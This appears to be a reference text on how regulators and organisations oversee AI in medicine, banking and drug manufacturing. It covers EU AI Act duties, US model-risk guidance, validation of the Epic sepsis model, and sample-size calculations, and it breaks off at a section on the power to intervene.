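# Technical oversight of AI in regulated fields: which practices work, which are unproven and how regulators can check them

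## What technical oversight is and what regulators ask for

Technical oversight means monitoring an AI system in use and correcting it to reduce harm. The term also covers the methods, tools and assigned people needed to do this. Hospitals, banks, drug manufacturers, transport operators and public authorities all use AI under rules that call for some kind of oversight. Those rules rarely prescribe a method, and they give even less guidance on how an organisation could prove to an inspector that its method works.

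*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool that looks for brain haemorrhage on CT scans as a worked example. The software analyses each head scan, highlights suspect regions, estimates the probability that the patient is bleeding inside the skull, and can move the scan up the radiologist's worklist. A missed bleed can delay surgery, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. Errors are more likely when the patient moves during the scan, when earlier surgery has altered the anatomy, or when the scanner differs from those that produced the training data.

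The radiologist who reads the scan can ignore the tool's flag, correct the report, ask for a second opinion or call the neurosurgeons. But one radiologist sees too few scans to tell whether the tool misses more bleeds than it did last year, so senior radiologists and clinical safety officers check dashboards and audit logs for such a decline. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the company that sells it. Regulators can restrict the product or withdraw its certification.

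The company in this example is the provider, which builds or sells the AI system. The hospital is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The radiologist is a reviewer, a person assigned to check the system's outputs or behaviour, with the authority to intervene.

### Layers of oversight and the test of effectiveness

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it, to reduce the risks of a particular use sufficiently. Oversight in a hospital therefore begins when the hospital gives someone the role, trains them for it and fits it into how the department runs, not when a doctor happens to notice an error.

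The framework divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm, as when the radiologist corrects a report. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and leads to changes in the system or in how people use it, such as retraining the model or changing the order in which staff read scans. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. Information has to pass between the layers. If six radiologists each override the tool on a similar scan and none reports it, every patient may be safe, but the hospital still won't know the tool is faulty.

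Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. The presence of a reviewer or a high number of overrides is not enough to show this. Showing it requires a comparison with what would have happened to the same patients without the oversight, and serious harm is rare enough that one hospital could wait years for a clear difference. Organisations therefore tend to measure something easier, such as how many seeded errors (known wrong outputs placed among real ones) their reviewers catch. They then infer the effect on harm from that result, an inference that needs its own evidence in each field.

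The same framework describes three levels of ambition. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the middle level, they detect wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. At the highest, called synergy, they correct errors and leave sound outputs alone, to the point where person and machine together outperform either one alone. A radiology department whose doctors are good at detecting errors could still fall short of synergy if they also overturn many correct results.

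Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it usefully exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. The exercise tested whether people could fill in the template and learn from it, but did not measure harm.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also start from the reduction of risk and work back to the person doing the job. On their account a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

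- Causal power: the reviewer can change the system's behaviour or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or an override that colleagues routinely disregard, gives no such power.
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the reviewer can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
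- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A manager judged on filling vacancies quickly may have little wish to reopen the software's shortlist.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. So a hospital cannot make a radiologist responsible for an AI tool's errors merely by writing the duty into a job description. If the radiologist has twenty seconds per scan and no view of the tool's known weaknesses, nobody is in a position to carry out that duty.

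Good software can make the conditions harder to meet. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong, is especially likely when a system performs reliably. It is then rational for people overseeing the system to turn their attention elsewhere, and after a long run without bad consequences they can become careless.

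The four conditions are deliberately vague. Sterz and colleagues say a reviewer needs "sufficient" power and "sufficient" knowledge, but leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no new experiment. It helps an organisation find out why a reviewer would fail, but gives an inspector no figure to check.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that laws and standards use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during the system's operation to prevent failure. They use "oversight" for measures that either come afterwards or belong to policy and governance, and that serve to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid the next one. An appeal against an automated decision is oversight in this sense. A fuel injector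 pump works too fast for anyone to supervise, so it relies entirely on control through hard limits in the software.

Their terms do not correspond to the three layers. When a radiologist overrides a flag before anyone treats the patient, Gaube and colleagues would call it real-time oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would call it control. Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary between oversight and control can depend on documentation, since a factory can describe its quality inspectors as a check on an automated line or as part of the line. Technical oversight in the broad sense covers both.

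The distinction is still useful in practice because, as Manheim and Homewood argue, oversight can prevent harm only where it can trigger some form of control. An alarm that reports a rising miss rate protects nobody unless someone can then restrict the tool or switch it off. The same applies to an employee who must approve a computed decision and has no room to judge differently, a role that Manheim and Homewood regard as a veneer over an automated process.

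### The basic measurements

Measuring how well the haemorrhage tool performs requires ground truth, the correct answer for each case, which someone must establish independently of the AI system. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a bleed whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without a bleed whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all scanned patients who have a bleed. Since the tool produces a probability, someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a patient. Lowering that threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity.

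Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital scans 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a bleed, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The tool flags 90 of the bleeds and misses 10. Among the other 900 patients it raises 90 false alarms. Half of its 180 flags are therefore correct, a share known as the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

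In a clinic where only 2% of patients have a bleed, the same tool produces 18 correct flags and 98 false ones in 1,000 scans, so its positive predictive value falls to about 16%. Validation means a test, by people independent of the developers, of whether a system performs well enough for its stated use. This drop in predictive value is one reason why validation has to take account of where the deployer will use the system.

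Results are also less certain when the sample is small. If a tool's measured sensitivity is 90% on 100 bleeds, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) is roughly 83% to 94%. With 20 bleeds, it is about 70% to 97%. Results can also go out of date through drift, a change over time in the data or in how they relate to outcomes. Drift can degrade performance, and a new scanner may be enough to cause it.

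Two further measures describe the reviewers. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct. The false overrule rate is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. In the invented hospital, the tool produced 100 wrong outputs and 900 correct ones. If the radiologists overturn 9 of the correct outputs, their false overrule rate is 1%. A catch rate means little unless it is broken down by type of error. If the radiologists reverse 88 of the 90 false alarms but find only 2 of the 10 missed bleeds, their catch rate is 90%, but eight patients with bleeds still go home or wait.

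### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include credit scoring, sorting job applications and scoring exams. Six of the Act's articles matter most for oversight.

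| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically in logs |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions |
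| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent reviewers, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep logs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after the system reaches the market |

The European Commission's *Article 14* (online text current to 27 July 2026) comes closest to describing a reviewer's job. It requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables reviewers to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. A safe state is a condition, defined in advance, that a system moves to when someone stops it or it fails.

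Sterz and colleagues match most of this to their own conditions. The powers to override and to stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the provisions on understanding to epistemic access. The remaining condition, fitting intentions, has almost no counterpart in the legal text. They point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. A reviewer who cannot see that a scan was taken badly may have no reason to doubt the result.

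The wording on automation bias is also weak, because it only requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of the bias. A training slide could arguably achieve that, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether reviewers resist the bias. The article's only numerical rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

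Deployers also have duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must monitor the system following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on the market). They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

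Under Article 72, the provider's duties continue after the sale. The reasoning behind it, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, emphasises systems that keep learning in use, because they may develop risks that no earlier test could reveal.

None of the duties in Articles 9, 12, 14, 15 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but Parliament and Council postponed them that July through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text of the Act. The Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The earlier date applies to a bank's credit-scoring model, and the later one would normally apply to a haemorrhage detector sold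 as a medical device. The amendment does not change the wording of those five articles. The postponement does not name the chapter containing Article 72, but that article will have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly, and the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An inspector in 2029 could therefore find two similar tools in neighbouring hospitals, one subject to Article 14 and the other exempt.

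### Harmonised standards

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "effective" oversight but sets no numerical thresholds for either. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that complies with the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

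For some products, the standards also determine who does the checking. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer of a high-risk product may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, covering all the Act's requirements for the system itself. Manufacturers cannot assess their own high-risk products under these laws until those standards or specifications exist.

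The standards are late, which the recitals of the amending regulation list as one reason for the postponement, along with missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Drafts on human oversight and logging are in preparation, and the sections on reviewers and records discuss them. The Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

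Sterz and colleagues stress that even with a finished standard, the presumption can fail, and in a dispute courts must still decide whether the oversight of a particular system was effective within the meaning of Article 14. Because the article gives so little guidance on effectiveness, they see a risk that standards bodies will produce documents that do not survive legal scrutiny. Manheim and Homewood have a related concern, that the law rests on the assumption that oversight works and leaves standards bodies to define what oversight is.

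### General law and sector rules

The AI Act applies one set of duties to very different activities. Sector regulators start from a particular product or business and ask for evidence about it. A medical device regulator examines a tool for a stated clinical use, and US bank guidance deals with the models banks rely on (see the next section). Sector rules can be more exact because the regulator knows the typical failures and often how to establish ground truth. A general law covers uses, such as sorting job applications, that have no specialist product regulator.

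In practice the two overlap, and the 2026 amendments give sector-specific law a larger role. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that certain duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited for products such as medical devices. The maker of a haemorrhage detector may then be regulated mainly under medical device law. The hospital must still assign competent reviewers under Article 26 of the AI Act, which is not among the articles that can be limited.

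Machinery moves almost entirely to its own regulation. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add the AI Act's requirements on design, quality management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting to that regulation. These requirements don't include the duties of deployers, so a factory that runs AI-controlled machinery will have no equivalent of the hospital's duty under the AI Act. In civil aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the governance rules of financial services law. Medicine manufacturing is in neither annex and remains under that industry's own rules.

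### How the practices are graded

Since neither the general law nor the sector rules settle which oversight practices work, each practice in the following sections receives one of three grades. The grading is this reference's own, and no regulator has adopted it. It rests on three criteria:

- A written procedure with a measurable pass mark. "A radiologist checks every flagged scan" has no pass mark. "Reviewers catch at least 95% of seeded missed bleeds each quarter" has one, whatever the merits of that invented figure.
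- Evidence from real use. Measurements must come from working deployments and show that the practice does what it is for. Laboratory studies and simulations can support a practice but do not meet this criterion.
- A result that an outside inspector can reproduce. Working from the deployer's records, or by repeating the test, the inspector should reach the same result within a stated margin.

A practice is established if it meets all three criteria, partly established if it meets two, and unproven if it meets fewer. An unproven practice may still work very well, but the evidence to show it is missing. Practices are graded separately for each field, since a monitoring method with years of results in radiology may have none in benefits administration. Checking a reviewer's role against the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues is sensible, but it would count as unproven in every field for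 now because it has no pass mark, it has no results from real deployments, and two inspectors could disagree about what is "sufficient".

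## Setting acceptance limits and validating a system before use

A provider's accuracy figures come from its own test cases, so before a deployer relies on a system, validation has to show that the system makes few enough harmful errors on the deployer's cases. The work has seven steps, and their order matters because a team that sees the results before setting the acceptance limits can choose limits the system already meets.

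1. State the intended use. For the brain haemorrhage tool, this means naming the patients, the scanners and what staff will do with a flag. A tool that only moves scans up the worklist needs less evidence than one that lets staff leave unflagged scans until morning.
2. Choose the errors that matter. A single accuracy figure can hide them: where 2% of patients have a bleed, software that never flags anyone is 98% accurate.
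3. Set a limit for each of those errors, as a number, before testing begins.
4. Obtain independent test data, meaning cases that the developers have not used, and establish ground truth for them.
5. Test at the site of use. A hospital can run the tool silently, so that it scores real patients but no clinician sees the scores.
6. Check subgroups, such as older patients or those scanned on a particular machine.
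7. Record the limitations, including the kinds of case that the test did not cover, and give that record to the reviewers.

The third step involves a value judgement. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend settling decision thresholds with clinicians and patient groups. They measure clinical usefulness by net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false ones. Suppose doctors and patients agree that catching one bleed justifies four false alarms:

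net benefit = correct flags − (false flags ÷ 4)

The invented hospital in the previous section had 90 correct and 90 false flags per 1,000 scans, for a net benefit of 67.5. The clinic with 2% prevalence had 18 correct and 98 false flags, for a net benefit of −6.5. By this measure, the clinic would do better without the tool.

Skipping the fifth step can cause errors that no reviewer notices. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing deviations at a European drug company. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, it rated events low or medium, including some that deserved a high rating. Quality staff approved each rating because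 each looked plausible. The pattern appeared only when a periodic review compared several months of ratings by site. A test on the packaging site's past deviations could have exposed the problem before launch.

### Model validation in US banks

US bank supervisors have the most developed guidance on this work. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers complex methods, such as credit-scoring models, that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

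The guidance scales the effort to the risk. A model's inherent risk grows with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. Its materiality depends on how much of the bank's business relies on it and for what purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, watch its performance and check whether its use is growing. A material model needs fuller validation, normally before first use. That validation has three components.

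Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, so validators examine the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. For a credit model, they might ask whether data from years of low unemployment can support forecasts for a recession. Where theory is of little help, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Of the borrowers the model gave a 2% chance of default, about 2% should have defaulted. Before launch, the bank can run the model on past loans, a method called back-testing. But past loans leave out the applicants the bank rejected, and the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

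In ongoing monitoring, the bank repeats such comparisons as products, customers and markets change, to detect drift and other problems. If results move outside the bank's own performance thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

"Effective challenge" applies to all three components and to development. The Federal Reserve uses the term for critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. An analyst whose objections the lending department can ignore lacks that standing, much as a reviewer whose overrides are disregarded lacks causal power. The guidance places more weight on the rigour of the review than on the organisation chart, so it does not require a separate validation department.

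Banks often buy models from vendors that withhold the code or the training data. Under the guidance, the bank should still learn what data and design the vendor used, and compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance recommends measures such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate, so an examiner can only check a model against limits the bank chose.

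SR 26-2 also excludes generative models and agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, but it covers other kinds of AI. Banks must rely on their general risk management for the excluded systems. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including both excluded types. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

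### The EU draft for drug manufacturing

The EU's proposed rules for AI in drug factories are narrower than the banking guidance and much more exact about testing. They would form a new annex to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice, the quality rules that drug makers must follow. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectors, consulted on the draft in 2025. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* makes an expert in the manufacturing process responsible for the acceptance criteria, which need approval before testing starts and may differ between subgroups.

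A clause headed "No decrease" requires those criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A factory that wants to use software to look for cracked vials must therefore first measure how well its human inspectors find them. It should measure both kinds of error, since a model could find more cracks than the inspectors but discard far more sound vials.

The test data must cover the full range of inputs, including rare variations and every subgroup. There must also be enough data for "adequate statistical confidence", which the draft does not quantify. Several experts or a laboratory test may have to confirm the correct answers. The draft discourages using generative AI to produce test data.

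Detailed rules keep the test data away from the developers. A factory can collect the data after training ends or set them aside before training starts. If it sets them aside, it must restrict and log access and keep no copies elsewhere. It must also record when and how often it uses the data, because developers who adjust a model after each failed test gradually fit it to the test. Someone who has seen the test data should not help train the model, although a small organisation may allow this if that person works with a colleague who has not seen the data. The rules also cover physical objects, so a vial photographed for training should not normally be used again in the final test.

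The factory approves a test plan in advance and must justify any departure from it, failed criterion or omitted data. It keeps the plan, the data and, where relevant, the objects, so that an inspector could repeat the test. The draft uses "validation" for an earlier stage, in which developers tune the model, and "testing" for the independent check. The draft allows less testing where a person makes the final decision, provided the factory trains that person and monitors their performance as it would in any other manual process.

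The draft allows only static, deterministic models in critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model does not learn during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. The draft rules out generative models for critical uses. In other uses, it makes qualified staff responsible for checking the output of generative models.

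That exclusion may not remain in the final annex. The European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page on a workshop of 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing such technologies. The agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and whether any critical decisions should remain off limits to them. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a draft as of 4 November 2026, with a final version expected by the end of the year.

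### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and many health systems did not test such tools on their own patients.

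Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. They compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis built from surveillance criteria, diagnostic codes and clinical signs, using the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, of which 12% involved sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the sepsis patients it flagged. It identified 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

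The researchers also calculated the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and attributed the difference in results to the definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the author considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than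 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Three groups have since published tests of it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied four US health systems that had each tuned it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy that ran silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined an untuned copy that had run silently in the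 three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston.

| Test | Version | Hospital encounters | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, tuned | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, untuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

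The rows can't be strictly ranked because the patients and definitions of sepsis differ between them. But Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, and the second version did better at all four sites. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version.

The new version's results also depend heavily on the site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of the cases in the study. The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because such early scores are unreliable according to Epic's guidance. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them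 as misses lowers the share caught there to about 42%.

The definition of sepsis used as ground truth mattered just as much. When Dutta and colleagues applied three widely used definitions to the same encounters and scores, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The mix of patients also mattered, because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and many of those patients were easy to tell apart from septic ones. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A hospital that plans to use the alerts on its wards should therefore test them on ward patients.

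An alert also has to come before the doctors act. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and others, who found that the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only scores from before treatment. This may have happened because that version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected infection. A check of conceptual soundness could have raised that concern before anyone collected outcomes. The second version performed much better in this kind of test, although its AUROC at Mass General Brigham fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis.

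Tuttle and colleagues showed that a model's measured performance can depend on whether it is judged per hospital stay or per prediction. Judged once per stay, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for each true one. Judged on each prediction over the following eight hours, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and raised 24 false alerts for each true one. The other two groups obtained AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for single predictions over 4 to 12 hours. Those groups used tuned copies of the model and different averaging methods, which may explain part of the gap. A validation report that gives only the per-stay figure leaves out the performance staff will experience during a shift.

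The Tufts results also show why subgroups need separate checks. At the same threshold, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. In the older group it wrongly flagged about a third of patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% in the younger group. The 35% figure is based on 54 sepsis cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 49%.

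None of the three studies of the second version measured whether its alerts saved lives. For the first version, a before-and-after study by Cull and others found 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis after alerts began. Dutta and colleagues, who cite the study, consider it highly prone to bias, partly because it used billing codes to find the patients, and staff looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases.

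### How many cases a rare error requires

Suppose a hospital sets the limit that a system may miss at most 1% of serious cases, and wants 95% confidence that it meets this limit. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the probability of seeing no miss in *n* serious cases would be 0.99 to the power *n*. The hospital needs enough cases to bring that probability down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

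Validation therefore requires about 300 serious cases without a miss. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for the same calculation. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

If 2% of records contain a serious case, finding 300 serious cases takes about 15,000 records. Roughly half of samples that size will fall slightly short by chance, and about 16,500 records would give a 95% chance of finding at least 299. Someone must establish ground truth for the records the system did not flag, because they include any serious cases it missed. Drawing known serious cases from an archive saves work, but such a sample cannot measure false alarms, and it omits serious cases that no one recognised.

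Permitting one miss raises the requirement to 473 serious cases, or about 23,650 records. The hospital must choose the sample size and the permitted number of misses in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A test that permits no misses would also fail a system with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, about a quarter of the time. A larger test that permits a few misses separates good systems from bad ones more reliably.

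A hospital would need about 75,000 records to show that a system meets the same limit in each of five age groups of equal size and prevalence. With only 54 cases, as in the youngest Tufts group, a hospital could not rule out a miss rate of 5% even if the system missed none. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and typical of future ones, so 300 scans from one machine are weak evidence of how the system will perform on scans from another.

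Riley and colleagues say that many published validations are too small even for less demanding purposes. They simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model whose predicted risks were correct. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the apparent risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Riley and colleagues accept this as a starting point but recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting. It is too low for the 1% limit, because finding no misses in 100 serious cases shows only that the miss rate is probably below 3%.

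### Grade

Validation before use is partly established in hospitals. Tests on data from working hospitals have exposed faults that the provider had not revealed in its figures. An inspector with the same records, definition of the outcome and unit of analysis can recalculate the result. However, the sepsis studies measured performance without setting a limit in advance that the model had to meet.

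Setting limits and validating models is also partly established in banking. Banks can write their own numerical thresholds, and an examiner can repeat a back-test from their records. But SR 26-2 cites supervisory experience and publishes no measurements of how often validation catches a bad model. Effective challenge is unproven as a separate practice, because the guidance gives no way to measure whether reviewers have enough independence or standing.

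For drug manufacturing, the provisional grade is "partly established". The draft annex ties acceptance limits to the process being replaced and requires factories to keep what an inspector needs to repeat the test. It is not yet in force, so there is no evidence from factories working under it.

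## Assigning human reviewers and giving them power to act

Validation tells a deployer which errors a system makes and roughly how often. The deployer must then decide who will catch them. For each kind of error, a person can prevent the harm only if this holds:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

The time it takes to notice an error includes the wait until someone next looks. With the brain haemorrhage tool, a radiologist sees a wrongly flagged scan before anyone operates, so there is time to correct the error. If the tool leaves a bleed at the bottom of the worklist, nothing prompts the radiologist to open that scan sooner, and the patient may deteriorate within hours. If missed bleeds rise slowly, the harm builds up over months, so senior staff have time to spot the rise on the dashboards.

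### Choosing the kind of review

The European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-3, a standard on human oversight, to support the AI Act. In February 2026 VDE, the German electrical engineering association, still expected a single standard to cover oversight, logging and transparency (*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*), but oversight now has its own part. The standard applies to any sector and, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Germany's standards body published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October 2026.

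The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists risk scenarios first, then the "reaction timeframe" and then the selection of measures. It names three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The headings contain no time limits or definitions, so the explanations below use the terms' ordinary meanings.

In retrospective review, someone checks decisions after they take effect. This suits harm that develops slowly or that the deployer can undo. In alert-triggered intervention, a person does other work until the system or a separate alarm alerts them. This helps only with failures that trigger an alert, and a confident wrong answer may not trigger one. In continuous monitoring, a person watches throughout. In theory, this lets them notice failures soonest, but Sterz and colleagues warn that a normal person's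 mind wanders during such dull work.

The times in these examples are invented:

| Failure | Time until harm | Time a person needs | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software underpays a benefits claimant | 3 weeks, when rent is due | Up to 8 days, with a weekly check and a day to correct the payment | Retrospective |
| A controller lets a drug batch overheat | 30 minutes | 10 minutes from the alarm | On an alert |
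| A driverless shuttle heads for a closed lane | 20 seconds | 8 seconds for someone already watching | Continuous |
| An automatic brake ignores a pedestrian | 1 second | At least 2 seconds | None in real time |

A deployer should measure the third column in drills and plan for the slow responses. If the plant operator usually needs 10 minutes but takes 40 on one night in ten, the factory will lose the batch on those nights. One system may also need several kinds of review, as the haemorrhage tool does.

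For cases like the brake, the draft has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", but the heading does not show what the clause requires. Manheim and Homewood's answer for the fuel pump was hard limits in the software, and VDE likewise says that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. People can set those limits beforehand and study the records afterwards, but assigning an operator to step in within a second gives them a duty that nobody can perform.

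Another clause, "Limitations on residual risk", appears under the measures that deployers carry out. This suggests the draft limits how much risk a provider may leave for its customers to manage.

Until the standard is final, deployers can use a guideline on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). They can also consult a separate international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105 (DIN, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025), which closed for comments on 16 February 2026.

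### The power to intervene

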